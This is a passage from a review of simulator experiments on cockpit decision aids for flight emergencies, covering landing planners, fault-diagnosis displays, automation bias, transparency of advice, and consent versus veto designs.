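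### How crews manage without advice

Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014), in *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, tested ten two-pilot crews at NLR, the Dutch national aerospace laboratory. All 20 pilots flew the Airbus A330 professionally, and the researchers told them only that they were in an observation study. The crews had the usual alerts and checklists but no tool that recommended a recovery.

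The simulated flight was an A330 crossing the Atlantic from Europe to the Caribbean. Two computers normally manage the aircraft's fuel automatically. One was out of service before departure, which the rules allow, and during the flight the crew lost automatic fuel management altogether. The aircraft was also leaking 1.5 kg of fuel a second, or about 5.4 tonnes an hour. Without the automation, the crew had to work out for themselves that there was a leak.

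Each session ended when the crew had done nearly all the diagnosis they could and announced where they would land. The researchers then calculated how much fuel each crew would have had on arrival. Seven would have had between 2,500 and 4,500 kg, two would have had between 400 and 520 kg, and one would have run out before reaching the runway. Events did not happen at exactly the same time for every crew, which may explain part of this spread.

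Another measure starts from the point in the scenario when every crew had enough information to decide to divert, even if they had not yet diagnosed the leak. From there, the best crew flew 6% farther than the shortest route to a suitable airport, and the worst flew 49% farther. Six of the ten crews flew at least 31% farther, because they took longer to decide or chose a more distant airport.

Mohrmann and colleagues describe a "checklist bias", in which crews assumed that the checklists would make the problem clear. Working through the checklists changed the aircraft's configuration, which sometimes made the fault harder to understand. Crews did better when they knew how a fuel system works in general and cross-checked each other's actions.

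These explanations are less certain than the fuel figures. The researchers looked for causes by ranking the crews and comparing each one's behaviour with that of the next crew in the ranking. With only ten crews, two neighbours could differ in many other ways. But outcomes varied enough among qualified pilots to suggest that an adviser could help, perhaps simply by telling a crew to divert before they finish diagnosing the fault.

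### NASA's test of the landing planner

In 2010, Meuleau and colleagues put their Emergency Landing Planner, which ranks runways and routes by estimated risk, into a full-motion airliner simulator. Five crews of current or recently retired airline pilots spent two days there and flew 16 runs each. In each run they had one of three aids:

- The basic aid listed nearby airports, grouped by runway length.
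- The intermediate aid ranked the runways using the planner's risk model, but ignored the weather on the way and gave no route.
- The full planner ranked the runways and drew a route to each one.

The full planner appeared on the keypad displays that pilots already use to enter routes. Each option showed the runway's length, distance and direction, with short codes for its main risks, such as low cloud. When a pilot selected an option, the navigation display showed its route as a dashed line, and the crew could then edit or accept the route.

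Each run began in cruise. After one to three minutes, the simulator introduced damage to the vertical stabilizer, the horizontal stabilizer or the left wing. The crew picked a landing site and, in most runs, flew until they touched down or lost control, which typically took 35 to 40 minutes. The weather was either mild or severe, with thunderstorms and low cloud. There were three regions with two flight plans each. Combined with the three types of damage and two weather conditions, these made 36 scenarios, or 108 combinations of scenario and aid. Five crews flying 16 runs each could cover at most 80 of these combinations.

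The clearest result was that crews generally decided faster with the planner in severe weather. In a few very hard cases, they took more than 20 minutes with the basic aid and four to five minutes with the planner. In mild weather, Meuleau and colleagues found no objective improvement over either simpler aid. A large airport with a long runway was usually close by and the best choice, so crews found it easily from the basic list. In bad weather, they had to look through many airports to find one with acceptable conditions.

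The available routes can change within fifteen minutes. In one run with a damaged left wing, the aircraft had difficulty turning right. The planner's best route at the moment of damage included a right turn towards the runway, but that turn was no longer practical by the time the crew had decided.

The routes themselves gave no significant advantage in decision time or quality. When weather didn't block them, crews could fly to a point about ten miles out on the final approach, and even in bad weather they could build their own routes, though more slowly. This suggests that the ranking of runways accounted for most of the time saved.

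The researchers had expected the planner to help when either the weather or the damage was severe, but the severity of the damage made no difference. They suspect that the simulator's adaptive controller, which compensated for the damage, kept the aircraft so stable that the crews had time to compare options by hand. If they are right, the planner might help more on an aircraft without such a controller, where the crew would be too busy flying to search for a runway.

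### Whether the planner led to better choices

There is less evidence on decision quality. Several crews chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, which the planner had ranked low because of blowing snow, one-mile visibility and a strong crosswind. Almost every crew that tried it lost control during the approach or landing. The planner's first choice was a runway only 7,000 feet long, but it had good visibility and a strong headwind, and crews who went there generally landed successfully.

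These outcomes support the planner's ranking, but they don't show that the planner led crews to choose better, because Meuleau and colleagues don't say which aid the crews at Colorado Springs were using. Those crews may have had the basic aid, which didn't show the ranking, or they may have had the planner and rejected its good advice in favour of a long runway. Meuleau and colleagues also don't report the landing success rate for each aid, which would be the most direct measure of quality.

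Meuleau and colleagues had too few runs for firm statistical conclusions, and they describe many of their results as anecdotal. The pilots got to know the airports and the damage as they went along, so the researchers gave each crew the scenarios in a different order. Fatigue seemed to set in on the second afternoon, when some crews crashed in easier scenarios. Two of the three kinds of damage required unusually fast landings, and pilots who had flown fast military aircraft handled those landings much better. With only five crews, one pilot's experience could noticeably shift a comparison between aids.

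If they ran the experiment again, the researchers would split it in two. Pilots would first fly approaches to assigned airports, with varying aircraft damage and weather, to show how risky each approach was. The researchers would then correct the risk model before letting crews choose where to land. They could also measure decision quality better by comparing each choice with what had happened when other pilots flew the alternatives.

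The pilots preferred the full planner in all conditions, including mild weather, and felt that it reduced their workload. Several wanted it in the aircraft they already flew. Their preference does not show that they chose better runways with it. The preference makes sense even without faster decisions, because the planner drew a route guaranteed to clear the terrain and saved them the work of constructing one.

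### Damage that the pilots could not feel

The adaptive controller that gave crews time to think had caused crashes in an earlier NASA simulator study, in which Campbell and colleagues compared several such controllers in 2010. According to Meuleau and colleagues' summary, the controller compensated for the damage, so pilots did not realise when they were close to losing control. On final approach they slowed too much, which pushed one or more control surfaces towards the end of their travel. Once a surface could move no further, the nose suddenly dropped or the aircraft rolled upside down.

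In a 2010 experiment, Meuleau and colleagues added coloured bands to the main flight display to show the safe ranges of airspeed, bank angle and vertical speed. While all three stayed in the green, the pilot could readily control the aircraft. As the airspeed fell into the yellow, the green bands for bank angle and vertical speed shrank and eventually disappeared. The bank band could also allow a steeper turn to one side than to the other, for example when a wing was damaged.

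The experiment did not compare runs with and without the bands, so it cannot show how many crashes they prevented. The bands also came from the planner's model of the damaged aircraft, so an error in that model could colour an unsafe landing speed green.

### Suggesting a plan or checking the pilot's own

An adviser can propose a plan, or it can predict the outcome of a plan the pilot makes. Pritchett used the Emergency Flight Planner, which simulates a flight to the runway in a few seconds, to compare the two approaches. Twelve airline pilots each flew six runs on a desktop simulator of a Boeing 747. They used paper charts alone, charts with a version of the program that only tested plans they entered, or charts with a version that gave them a workable plan to start from. The researchers had prepared these plans in advance, so the experiment tested how pilots used a suggested plan, not whether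 software could generate one.

Half of the emergencies, such as an engine failure or a stuck rudder, changed how the aircraft flew. The other half, such as a cargo fire or a medical emergency, left it flying normally but made landing urgent. The pilots had 15 minutes to plan and then flew the approach down to 500 feet. The study measured how long they took to land, how well they flew the approach and how hard they found the work. It could not measure whether either version sped up decisions, because the planning time was fixed.

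In six of the 72 runs, the pilot failed to get the aircraft into a stable descent along the radio beams that lead to the runway. A real crew would have had to circle round and try again. Four of the six failures happened in hurried descents during the urgent emergencies. In five of them, the pilot was not using the program as the main reference. Pritchett treats this as very preliminary evidence that the program could prevent such errors. The caution is appropriate because a third of the runs used charts alone, and pilots in the others could ignore the program's plan.

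Pilots did worse with the version that only tested plans than with no program. They took longer to land with it than under either of the other conditions, and reported a higher workload while planning. The plans they built with it were on average 1.5 minutes longer than the prepared ones. Part of the problem may have been the keypad, which they found cumbersome, so a better interface might improve these results. The journal version, *Development and evaluation of a cockpit decision-aid for emergency trajectory generation* (2001), concludes that such an aid must be able to suggest safe trajectories to be usable in operation.

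Pilots did not land significantly faster with a prepared plan than with charts alone, but they liked the prepared plan best. Pritchett converted their paired comparisons into preference weights of 68% for the version with a prepared plan, 21% for charts and 11% for the version that only tested plans. These weights measure how strongly the twelve pilots preferred each version, not how many of them chose it.

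Pilots were also more willing to exceed the speed limits for extending the flaps during a fire or medical emergency, and some exceeded even the margin they had said was acceptable. They were more careful when the aircraft was damaged. The prepared plans always stayed within the published limits, so a pilot with smoke in the cabin might have rejected one as too slow. Scoring decisions by landing time alone would favor faster landings in both kinds of emergency.

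### When more detailed advice adds little

Pritchett's report also covers an experiment in which twelve US Army helicopter pilots dealt with 14 failures in a full-motion simulator. An extra screen gave them information at one of six levels, from a general description of the fault to recovery instructions. Excluding a final test of wrong advice, the pilots responded correctly in 122 of 132 cases, which left little room for any display to improve their decisions.

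The researchers also planned to measure response time, but could not decide whether a response began when the pilot named the procedure, reached for a switch or finished the action. They dropped the measure and relied on the pilots' own accounts.

More pilots found the screen helpful as the diagnosis became more detailed, up to the third level. Explaining the effects of the fault or telling the pilot what to do brought no further increase. At the highest level, fewer pilots said the screen had sped up their decision than at the level below, and more said it had slowed them down than at any other level. A plausible reason is that an instruction takes longer to verify than a diagnosis. Pilots mainly needed to know which failure had occurred when they had practised it, but they benefited from more information when the failure was unfamiliar.

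### An expert's ranking as the right answer

In *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid* (2012), Watts, Christmann and colleagues at Georgia Tech measured decision quality directly by asking which airport a retired or serving airline pilot would choose.

Eight airline pilots, one recently retired, each acted as first officer in a cockpit mock-up while a recorded captain described the emergency. They had to choose a landing site but did not fly to it. Each pilot handled eight emergencies, for a total of 64 runs, plus one uneventful flight so that they would not always expect a failure.

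All the runs used a planning aid that listed possible landing sites with a score for each. In half of them, the pilot also had a dial that filtered the list by type of site, so the study compared two versions of the aid. The researchers judged each choice by its place in a ranking that one very experienced commercial pilot had made beforehand with no time limit.

| Measure | With the dial | Without the dial |
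|---|---|---|
| Average time to choose | 115.3 s | 104.4 s |
| Chose the expert's first or second site | 84% | 66% |
| Average number of sites examined | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload rating | 51.1 | 54.9 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With eight pilots, the test had only about a 7% chance of detecting a time difference of the observed size, so it could easily have missed a real effect. According to the paper's abstract, the dial led to better choices in most cases and faster ones in unfamiliar emergencies. The averages point that way, but the statistical tests confirm neither effect.

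However, the pilots all said that the dial improved the aid, with half calling it "better" and half "much better".

The measure of quality is also flawed because the scores on the pilots' screens came from the same expert whose ranking served as the right answer. A pilot who always took the highest-scored site would have earned a perfect result, so the study partly measured how often pilots agreed with the aid. They chose its top site in 58% of the runs, but only one of the eight did so in the fire emergency. One pilot commented that in a fire "the only piece of information necessary is the nearest runway". Pilots who disagreed with the expert may have been weighing speed differently, and the runs did not continue to a simulated landing that could have shown who was right.

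Familiarity with the emergency affected decision time more clearly than the dial did. Pilots took an average of 95 seconds to decide in emergencies they had trained for, such as an engine failure, and 125 seconds in unfamiliar ones, such as a stuck elevator. The expert considered all but one of the decisions fast enough. The exception took 218 seconds after an engine failed during the climb, which was too long at that altitude. Some pilots took about as long in cruise, where the delay did not pose the same danger.

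### Advice about failed computers

Recovery advice can also concern the aircraft's computers. In integrated modular avionics, many functions share a set of computer modules. When a module fails, software can move its functions to another one, or switch off less important services to keep the essential ones running. Most researchers aim to do this automatically and with as little effect on the pilot as possible. In *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Safety-Critical Systems*, Montano (2011) argues that this leaves the pilot out of decisions that affect safety. He describes an advisory system called SaIRA that presents the alternatives for the pilot to choose from.

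Montano tested SaIRA in seven experiments with 13 civil pilots. Some experiments varied the kind of information on the display, and one varied the time pressure. Montano recorded the percentage of correct decisions separately from the time taken, and used eye tracking and questionnaires to assess attention and workload. Montano reports that SaIRA improved the pilots' decision accuracy and performance, and reduced workload and frustration under heavy time pressure.

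This is a stronger claim about decision quality than those from the landing studies, and the separate measure of accuracy is an advantage. But 13 pilots is a small group for seven experiments, and if one pilot answers differently, a result based on all 13 changes by almost eight percentage points. The pilots' choices were also about computer configurations, so the gains may not carry over to choosing a runway.

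### An assistant that carries out the checklist

*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Cranfield University and Rolls-Royce that goes beyond advice and works through an engine shutdown checklist by itself. Four professional pilots tried it in a simulated Airbus A330, each flying alone in a scenario where the other pilot was incapacitated. After a warning of high oil temperature in the left engine, the assistant showed each action with a countdown, typically of five to ten seconds, and then carried it out unless the pilot stopped it.

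Each pilot flew six or eight scenarios. The researchers varied whether the assistant communicated through the display, a spoken commentary or a moving throttle lever, and whether the pilot was seated or away from the controls when the failure began. The findings are the four pilots' opinions of the assistant, given in interviews after the runs. The researchers report no measurements of decision time, decision quality or workload, so the study cannot show whether the assistant helped the pilots.

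The pilots liked the idea of handing over some of the work, but found that watching the assistant became a task in itself. One said, "Now I can't be PF [pilot flying] because I'm reading the ECAM". The spoken commentary could drown out air traffic control. The pilots also worried that nobody was checking that the assistant had chosen the correct engine. If they intervened, the whole system switched off and left them with a half-finished checklist.

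The order of the actions was also a problem. The simulated aircraft was too high to hold its altitude on one engine, so the pilots wanted to increase thrust on the good engine, arrange a descent with air traffic control and only then secure the faulty engine. The assistant started with the checklist, which was a valid procedure, but the pilots thought other tasks were more urgent.

The same four pilots had helped design the assistant and had suggested the timings for its actions. When they tried it in the simulator, they found those timings too fast. This is a reason for caution about any study that relies on pilots' preferences.

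Some of the pilots asked for longer countdowns, but one pointed out that a long countdown would keep drawing attention away from everything else. Another suggestion was to require the pilot's consent instead of offering a veto, with a button to start the automatic actions, so that the pilot could first deal with the descent and the radio.

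## Simulator experiments on explanations and wrong advice

Asking for the pilot's consent protects the aircraft only if the pilot checks the proposal before approving it. To find out whether people check, researchers have to give them wrong advice and record how they respond.

### What agreement rates leave out

Many studies of advisory systems report how often pilots agreed with the system. In an invented example, three crews respond differently to a system's 100 proposals, 5 of which are wrong.

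| Crew | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Overall agreement | Wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 98% | 60% | 96% | 3 |
| Rejects a few at random | 96% | 96% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The selective crew and the random crew agree with the system equally often, but the selective crew stops two of the five wrong actions while the random crew stops almost none. The crew that accepts everything has the highest agreement rate and carries out the most wrong actions. To judge how well crew acceptance works as a check, researchers need to measure separately how often crews accept right proposals and how often they accept wrong ones, since a larger gap between the two rates means a better check.

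Even the selective crew is only a modest safeguard. It rejects about two correct proposals, so half of its rejections are mistakes. A proposal is 95% likely to be correct before the crew reviews it and about 97% likely to be correct if the crew accepts it.

The same two rates can measure whether an explanation helps the crew. It helps if it leads them to accept more right proposals or fewer wrong ones. If it raises acceptance of both by the same amount, it has only made the system more persuasive.

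### Explanations for diversion advice

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner ranks runways and routes by estimated risk. NASA adapted it for a ground station from which an operator would support airliners with a single pilot on board. Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, had 35 airline pilots act as ground operators during simulated emergencies. The script required them to end up with the planner's top recommendation, so their final choices cannot be used to assess their judgement.

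The questionnaires are more useful. Over 80% of the pilots reported looking at another airport or runway before accepting the top one, though 43% of these looked at only one alternative. In 27% of the runs, pilots apparently did not understand why the planner had preferred its top choice. One commented, "No clue why the recommendations were picked." The other 73% may overstate how well the display explains the planner's choices, since an experienced pilot can often guess why a runway is suitable without its help.

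NASA then varied the explanation. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, report a 2016 experiment in which 12 airline pilots each worked through six scenarios, choosing diversions for six aircraft per scenario under time pressure. The recommendation came in three forms:

- The basic form gave the airport, runway, approach and distance.
- The second added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55%.
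- The third added the reasons for that estimate.

In all three, pilots could look up the data behind the recommendation. The best option had an estimated success rate of 80 to 100% for half of the aircraft and 40 to 65% for the other half.

Pilots gave higher trust ratings and checked the recommendation less as the explanation got fuller. They opened the weather reports or approach charts behind the recommendation 62 to 65% of the time with the basic form, and 28 to 44% of the time with either of the fuller forms. Once pilots had the number, adding the reasons made almost no difference.

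The number also affected when pilots looked for alternatives. This table shows the share of aircraft for which they examined an airport or runway other than the recommended one.

| Aircraft | Basic form | With estimate | With estimate and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Pilots searched equally often for low-risk and high-risk aircraft when they had no estimate, but the estimate led them to search less for the low-risk ones while they kept searching for the high-risk ones. This is a sensible use of limited time if the estimates are right.

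Sadler and colleagues found that fuller explanations had no statistically significant effect on pilots' agreement with the recommended diversion, although they list higher agreement among the benefits of such explanations. Pilots took the recommended diversion in 73 to 95% of cases, depending on the condition. Agreement varied significantly with risk and was lower for the high-risk aircraft.

The study cannot show whether the extra trust in the planner was justified. The planner always recommended the option it rated best, and the researchers didn't include any recommendation they knew to be wrong. The figures would look the same whether pilots who checked less were saving time sensibly or had become careless. A pilot who rejected a high-risk recommendation had to choose an option the planner rated as even riskier. That pilot may have noticed a factor the planner didn't account for, or may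 have picked a worse runway.

### When the planner lacked a fact

An earlier and simpler NASA study, *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014), did include poor advice. It showed 12 commercial pilots slides instead of using a working simulator. Each pilot ranked diversion options in six scenarios. In three, the pilots and the planner had the same relevant information. In the other three, the pilots had information that the planner lacked, such as a passenger's need for medical care, so the planner's top option was not the best choice.

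The researchers listed the options in random order. The basic version did not show the pilots the planner's evaluation of any option. A second version added the planner's estimate of success for each option, and a third added the reasons. Ho and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each pilot's ranking and the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Planner's information | No estimate | With estimate | With estimate and reasons |
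|---|---|---|---|
| Had the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Lacked a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The figures without an estimate measure how closely the pilots' own judgement matched the planner's. When pilots saw the estimate, they rightly agreed with the planner more if it was well informed, but not if it was poorly informed. Adding the reasons did not increase agreement with the good advice, but it seemed to increase agreement with the poor advice. The gap between the two rows was 0.30 without an estimate, 0.62 with the estimate, and 0.33 with the reasons added.

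The differences between versions were not statistically significant, with only 24 rankings for each version. If the result held up, it would be striking, because giving reasons is the usual remedy for a system that users do not understand. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing, and that the particular scenarios may explain the jump. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons. One said it had helped him catch something he would otherwise have missed, which is plausible in the scenarios where the planner had the relevant information.

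A true explanation can still mislead. The planner might correctly list an airport's long runway, light winds and good visibility without showing the pilot that it had no information about the sick passenger. A list of the factors the planner had left out might have been more useful here than a better explanation of those it had included.

### Pilots who received a wrong diagnosis

In Pritchett's helicopter experiment, the extra screen gave the 12 pilots correct information about 13 failures, then a wrong diagnosis of a final failure. The left engine was losing power, and the right one was keeping the helicopter in the air. The screen displayed a diagnosis of a broken drive shaft on the right engine and an instruction to shut that engine down.

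A quick look at the instruments could seem to confirm this, because both faults lower the speed reading of the left engine. The torque readings, which show how much turning force each engine supplies, showed the error. A broken right shaft would have lowered the torque on the right, but the low reading was on the left.

| What the pilot did | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Ignored the screen and followed the correct procedure | 5 |
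| Shut down the good engine and crashed | 4 |
| Reduced power on the good engine, then noticed and recovered | 2 |
| Reduced power on the good engine, then landed without resolving the conflict | 1 |

The pilots knew how to handle this fault. All of them had correctly dealt with a similar one earlier in the session, when the right engine was failing. Total flying hours did not explain who followed the screen, since each group included both experienced and less experienced pilots.

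With so few pilots, the true crash rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The set-up may also have raised it. In the failure just before this one, the screen had correctly warned of a failing rotor blade that no other instrument showed, so the pilots had good reason to believe it. The researchers had also told half of them to treat the screen as a primary source. The other pilot in the cockpit was an experimenter who followed orders and never discussed the failure, whereas a real second pilot might have asked about the torque.

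Pritchett tested airline pilots with a different kind of error, one in the Emergency Flight Planner's model of the aircraft. In a final run, damage made it harder for the simulated 747 to turn left, but the program predicted the flight path as if right turns were harder. Eight of the 12 pilots had the program, and four of them appeared to follow its plan. Three of these four flew past the radio beam that leads to the runway, compared with two of the other eight pilots. Following the plan added an average of 178 seconds and 12.2 nautical miles to the flight.

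This error was easier to recover from than the false engine diagnosis, because the pilots could see the aircraft leaving the predicted path and turn back. They lost about three minutes, which would matter more in a fire than after a jammed aileron. Half of the pilots who had the program didn't follow it, so automation bias was far from universal here either.

Faulty automation also misled pilots in other experiments. In a study of route planning by Layton, Smith and McCoy, which Pritchett cites, faulty information from the system led roughly 40% of pilots to choose poor flight plans. Mosier and Skitka, who introduced the term "automation bias", and their colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire warning in simulator experiments. The pilots generally shut the engine down, even though its other instruments looked normal.

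### People who looked and still missed the error

An obvious explanation for these results is that people stop looking at the instruments. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* by recording which readings people opened before they accepted a diagnosis. The participants were 56 engineering students, not pilots, who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. They had trained on the system for several hours and passed a test on its faults.

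One group of 14 students diagnosed and managed every fault without help. Three other groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed faults automatically. It gave one group only the diagnosis, gave another recommended actions as well, and for the last carried out the actions once the student approved. The researchers warned the students who had the aid that it was not perfect and told them to check it. After 18 correct diagnoses in the main experiment, it gave a wrong one.

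| Help from the aid | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 43% |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 50% |
| Diagnosis, then actions on approval | 36% |

The differences between these groups were not significant. In all, 18 of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not unusually hard to diagnose.

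Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues conclude from this experiment and a second one that people can go wrong by skipping part of the check, dismissing evidence that contradicts the aid, or looking at the evidence without taking it in.

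Opening the right page doesn't show that someone read it carefully, which weakens any study that counts opening it as a completed check. Sadler and colleagues counted a recommendation as verified if the pilot had viewed the weather data or approach chart. Some of the pilots in the 62 to 65% may have read the weather carefully, and others may have glanced at it after making up their minds. A better test would be to plant a contradiction on the page and see whether the pilot mentions it.

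The aid was still worth having when it was right. With it, the three supported groups diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91% for the students without one. These figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable such an aid must be. If q is the share of faults that it diagnoses correctly, and people catch and correct 57% of its errors, then it beats unaided diagnosis when

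q + 0.57(1 − q) > 0.91, which means q > 0.79.

An aid that was right nine times out of ten would therefore reduce wrong diagnoses overall, even though people miss many of its errors. This estimate assumes that everyone who rejects a wrong diagnosis then finds the right one. It also assumes that people would treat a less reliable aid in the same way, when they would probably check it more. Because the estimate counts all errors equally, an aid that removed ten harmless mistakes but introduced one engine shutdown would count as an improvement even though it made flying less safe.

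### Consent and veto

How much the system does by itself may also affect how well people check it. *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three levels of help with the atmosphere controls of a simulated spacecraft. At the lowest level, the software guided the operator in finding the fault. At the middle level, it gave a diagnosis and recovery advice. At the highest level, it also carried out the recovery, subject to the operator's approval or veto.

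In 10% of the trials, the support failed completely and the operators had to find the fault themselves. Fault-finding slowed less among operators with the highest level of automation than among those at the middle level, who had received advice. Lorenz and colleagues explain that while the aid was working, operators at the highest level had no recovery steps to carry out, so they had time to study the faults, while those at the middle level were busy following the advice.

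This is a reasonable explanation, and it counts against the assumption that keeping people busy with the procedure keeps them informed. But Manzey and colleagues point out that practice effects were strong and that time pressure differed between the levels, because operators at the highest level had a fixed time to veto. A complete failure of support also differs from wrong advice, because an operator notices when the advice disappears and has no false diagnosis to overcome.

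Manzey and colleagues' own results were less favourable. The students whose aid carried out the actions on approval spent less time checking than those who received only a diagnosis. For the most complex faults, they tended to skip the last steps of the check, which required them to operate the system's controls. They also controlled the system slightly worse by hand at the end than at the start, while the other two supported groups improved.

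Neither experiment compared consent with veto while keeping everything else the same. The highest level in Lorenz and colleagues' study is usually cited as a veto system, but the abstract describes it as approval or veto. Manzey and colleagues tested only consent, and the Cranfield and Rolls-Royce trial of a shutdown assistant tested only veto.

The main difference should appear when the person doesn't respond at all. Suppose a crew is too busy to answer 10 of the system's proposals, and 5% of proposals are wrong. Under consent, nothing happens in any of the 10 cases, so on average the crew loses 9.5 right actions and avoids half a wrong one. Under veto, the system carries out all 10. Consent is then the better choice only if

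harm from a wrong action > 19 × harm from omitting a right one.

The ratio will rarely be that high for a radio setting, but it could be much higher for shutting down an engine in a twin-engine aircraft, because leaving a damaged engine running for another minute may do little harm, while stopping the only good one may be fatal. Choosing consent or veto separately for each action therefore fits these results better than using a single level of automation for the whole system.

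Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question more broadly whether existing data on levels of automation are suitable for design decisions in complex work. The spacecraft simulations involved one operator and a handful of subsystems. An airline crew has two pilots, who must also fly the aircraft and talk to air traffic control, and any of these differences could change how much the pilots check the advice.

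### Showing the situation without giving a command

One possible remedy is to tell pilots what is wrong and let them choose what to do. Sarter and Schroeder tested this in 2001 with ice on an aircraft's wings or tailplane. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, one aid told pilots which surface had iced up, and another also told them what to do. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid than without one when the aid was correct, but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong. They often followed the wrong advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it did not fit.

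The drop was larger for the aid that gave commands. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in an experiment on military command decisions, where accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one specific decision. This is some evidence that wrong advice does less damage when an aid shows people the situation instead of telling them what to do.

Giving only a diagnosis does not remove the harm from wrong advice, because a diagnosis is already a conclusion. In the life-support experiment, 43% of the students who received only a diagnosis accepted the wrong one, about the same as in the other groups. A display that shows more of the evidence might do better. For instance, the helicopter screen could have shown the two torque readings beside its diagnosis, along with the reading that a broken shaft would produce. A pilot could then have seen the contradiction without knowing where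 to look for it.

*Aviate, Navigate* (Rijndorp, 2016) applies a similar idea to a damaged aircraft that can turn more easily one way than the other. Existing displays don't show pilots how such damage limits their choices. Rijndorp added the limits to the main flight and navigation displays so pilots could see which manoeuvres and positions remained within reach and plan their own route. The argument for this design is that every emergency is partly new, and a pilot who understands the limits can deal with circumstances the designer of an automatic planner did not foresee.

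Rijndorp tested the displays with pilots in a simulator and cautiously concluded that they may improve short-term planning and reduce mental workload. For the simulation, Rijndorp built a simplified aircraft model with known limits, because no working system could predict those limits in flight. The result therefore supports using the display to present correct limits. A pilot may find it harder to doubt a wrong limit than a wrong command, because a shaded area on a flight display looks like a fact about the aircraft.

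### Starting from the pilot's own plan

Another remedy is for the pilot to make a plan first and for the software to criticise it. If the software is wrong, it then objects to a good plan or fails to object to a bad one the pilot had already chosen, rather than recommending a bad plan itself. In either case, the pilot has an independent view to compare with the software's.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the value of that independence. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and the pilot, working alone, is wrong in 10. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only one case in 200. They disagree in about 14 cases out of 100, and each disagreement gives the pilot a reason to check again. A pilot who reads the software's answer first may never form a separate view, and then has no disagreement to notice.

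However, the pilot's and the software's errors will often be related. A false sensor reading can mislead both, and comparing their conclusions will then not reveal the error. Making a plan also takes time and effort, as the airline pilots in Pritchett's study found when they used the version of the program that only tested their own plans.

A critic also depends on its model of the aircraft. In the run with the reversed model, the critic could approve a left turn the aircraft was unable to make. Pritchett did not report separate results from that run for pilots with the testing and prepared-plan versions, and with four pilots in each group the comparison would have meant little.

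A less demanding design helps the pilot reason from the start without requiring a finished plan. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested it with 32 professional pilots choosing diversions. The study compared recommendations with continuous support, which gives pilots relevant information throughout the decision. Continuous support could help pilots reason forwards from the situation and think beyond what the system covered. Pilots decided faster when they had both kinds of help, but a recommendation that appears partway through may interrupt their own reasoning, which can reduce the benefit.

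Of the designs that start with the pilot, this one has the most promising result, probably because the crew can learn which nearby airports have fog or a short runway during an uneventful cruise. If the engine then loses oil pressure, they can judge a recommendation against what they already know. Faster decisions are useful, but decision speed does not measure how many wrong recommendations the crew would reject.

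### Showing how uncertain the advice is

Two studies support showing crews a numerical estimate of uncertainty, which can help them decide which proposals to check. Pilots in Sadler and colleagues' study used it this way, searching for alternatives twice as often for the high-risk aircraft as for the low-risk ones. In Ho and colleagues' study, the gap between agreement with good advice and agreement with poor advice was largest in the version that showed only the estimate.

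The number must measure the right thing, though. NASA's planner estimated the chance of landing on the first attempt. A 34% estimate did not mean a 66% chance of a crash, which the researchers had to explain to the pilots in training. The estimate also did not measure the chance that another airport was better, so the pilots were right to judge the two separately. Sadler and colleagues noticed that pilots seemed to accept the planner's risk estimates but doubted that it had found the best airport when the risk was high.

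The estimate also comes from the same model as the advice. If the planner has the wrong fault, or lacks information about the sick passenger, it can give a high estimate for a poor choice. Pilots who check only when the estimate is low will then tend to miss these errors. In the false engine diagnosis, a confidence figure based on the same reasoning as the diagnosis might have read 95% and made the four crashes more likely. A warning that the torque readings did not fit the diagnosis would have been more useful.

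Training crews with an aid that sometimes gives wrong advice is a cheaper remedy, and some evidence supports it. In earlier life-support experiments that Manzey and colleagues summarise, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more likely to skip part of the check. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. An airline could include wrong advice in simulator training, as instructors already include engine failures. It is uncertain how long the effect would last, because months of correct advice in service could weaken it.

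### The case for one clear recommendation

Checking takes time, and in some emergencies the delay does more harm than the errors that checking would catch. In the example of 100 proposals, the selective crew carries out three wrong actions and the crew that accepts everything carries out five. If checking took so long that four otherwise safe cases ended badly, the selective crew would have seven bad outcomes and would have done better to accept everything.

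Pritchett notes that when existing cockpit systems help pilots avoid other aircraft or the ground, they plan over seconds to minutes and usually aim at one goal with one manoeuvre. A ranked list of climbs would not help a pilot who is about to hit a mountain. Sadler and colleagues describe a model of transparency by Chen and colleagues in which an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected result, because reading the reasons could delay the decision too long.

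The life-support experiment supports part of this case. Students whose aid acted once they approved identified faults in an average of 20.9 seconds, versus about 28 seconds for the other two supported groups. They also kept the oxygen level within its limits better than those who received only a diagnosis. They accepted the wrong diagnosis no more often than the others, so there was no sign that the extra speed made them less accurate, but with 14 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in accuracy.

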